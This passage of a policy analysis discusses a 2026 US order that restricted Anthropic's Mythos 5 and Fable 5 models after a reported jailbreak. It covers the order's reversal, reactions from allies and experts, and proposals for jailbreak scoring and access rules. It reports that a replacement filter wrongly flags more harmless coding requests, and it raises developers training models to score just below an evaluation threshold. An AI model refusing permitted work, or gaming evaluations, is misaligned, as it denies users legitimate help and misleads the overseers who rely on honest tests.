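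The administration presented the order as temporary. InfoQ (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release". On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

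By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

### What each side concluded

Supporters of the order saw it as proof that the government could act quickly to protect the country. The America First Policy Institute credits the order with keeping the models from foreign adversaries and expects the government to need such powers again. An administration official applied the usual argument for a head start to the government, telling Axios that any model at Mythos level or above should go through it so that national security agencies could strengthen their own systems first.

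Stamos concluded that the government had hurt defenders and might do so again. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a fear that developers will now remove abilities that security teams rely on. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms from the new filter suggest she was at least partly right.

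The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This applies to open-weight models but not very well to Fable 5, which disappeared worldwide within hours because it ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The order was easy to enforce, but it is less clear whether it kept anything useful from an adversary.

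If Anthropic's tests were right, Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon had reported. In the model above, the lag for that ability was zero, and so was the head start. Officials may instead have feared that someone would extend the jailbreak to the full abilities of Mythos. In that case the order would have gained up to 18 days, but for the first two weeks it also took Mythos 5 away from the approved organisations that were supposed to use the time. The public can't tell which fear was decisive. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the government presented its evidence verbally, and the settlement left no published standard for future orders. The think tank warns that companies may reveal fewer weaknesses if doing so can lead to a recall.

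Four members of the House of Representatives raised similar concerns in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). On 18 June, they asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, S&P Global reported. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had only blunt tools because it lacked a standard process for judging a model's risks.

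### Allies that depend on American models

A developer that controls access to its model can cut off a thief, but its government can use the same control to cut off an ally. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

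Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such countries could end up worse off than their attackers. An ally can lose access to the best models for defence while hostile groups still use models that are nearly as good, by downloading open weights or misusing commercial accounts. Something like this happened in June, when the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos while Kimi K2.7 remained available to anyone.

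The American argument is that access granted to an ally may spread further. The telecom company in the White House's complaint was, if the complaint is accurate, a foreign customer with business ties to China. But the government could have dealt with that by having the one company removed, and Anthropic says it had already removed it. Barring every foreign national also excluded allied organisations without such ties.

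Assurances from the US government may not be enough to restore confidence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate, because a single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 and a country would have to keep paying to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep copies of open-weight models, and build domestic computing centres to run them, which they estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This would give a country a minimum level of defence that no foreign government could withdraw, though it would not match the best models.

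Some countries are already looking for alternatives. RUSI mentions a British consortium, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a national programme in Singapore that builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that countries worried about an American cut-off would probably turn to Chinese models. If they did, their business could help fund the developers whose open-weight releases end the defenders' head start. American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to keep foreign customers connected, but the June order overrode it.

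### Wider access or government-led access

Critics of the June order don't agree on what should replace it. Stamos and his fellow signatories wanted defenders to get the models back. Graylin and Rosenwasser favour better regulation of AI at home. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. It contrasts the American framework, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which states in public law when officials may demand access to a model.

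Published rules would let allies and companies plan ahead and make favouritism easier to spot. But a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. A government might therefore reasonably publish the criteria and the appeals process but keep the test questions secret.

Anthropic also wants legislation. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. After the order, the company began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low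 on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the affected developer scored the jailbreaks. In August, a group of senators asked the administration, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework.

Others want the government to have a larger role. CSIS supports the 30-day review before release, provided the process is as transparent as possible. It also wants Congress to pay for repairs by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which would help defenders that restricted programmes tend to leave out.

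The America First Policy Institute would go further and include models that companies haven't announced. It says that in early 2026 developers' staff were using models about two months ahead of the public frontier. If a foreign state stole one of these, it could have stronger tools than any American defender outside the company. The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to such models, requiring companies to give agencies access, or requiring regular reports on what the models can do.

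Early government access would be useful, since the tests on classified systems found weaknesses that an adversary might otherwise have found first. But it would also mean more accounts to protect and more potential insiders to watch, at the point when a stolen model would be most valuable. Allies might suspect the agencies of keeping some flaws secret to use in their own attacks. Giving agencies regular reports instead would avoid most of these problems because officials wouldn't need to use the model, but they couldn't use a report to search their own networks for flaws.
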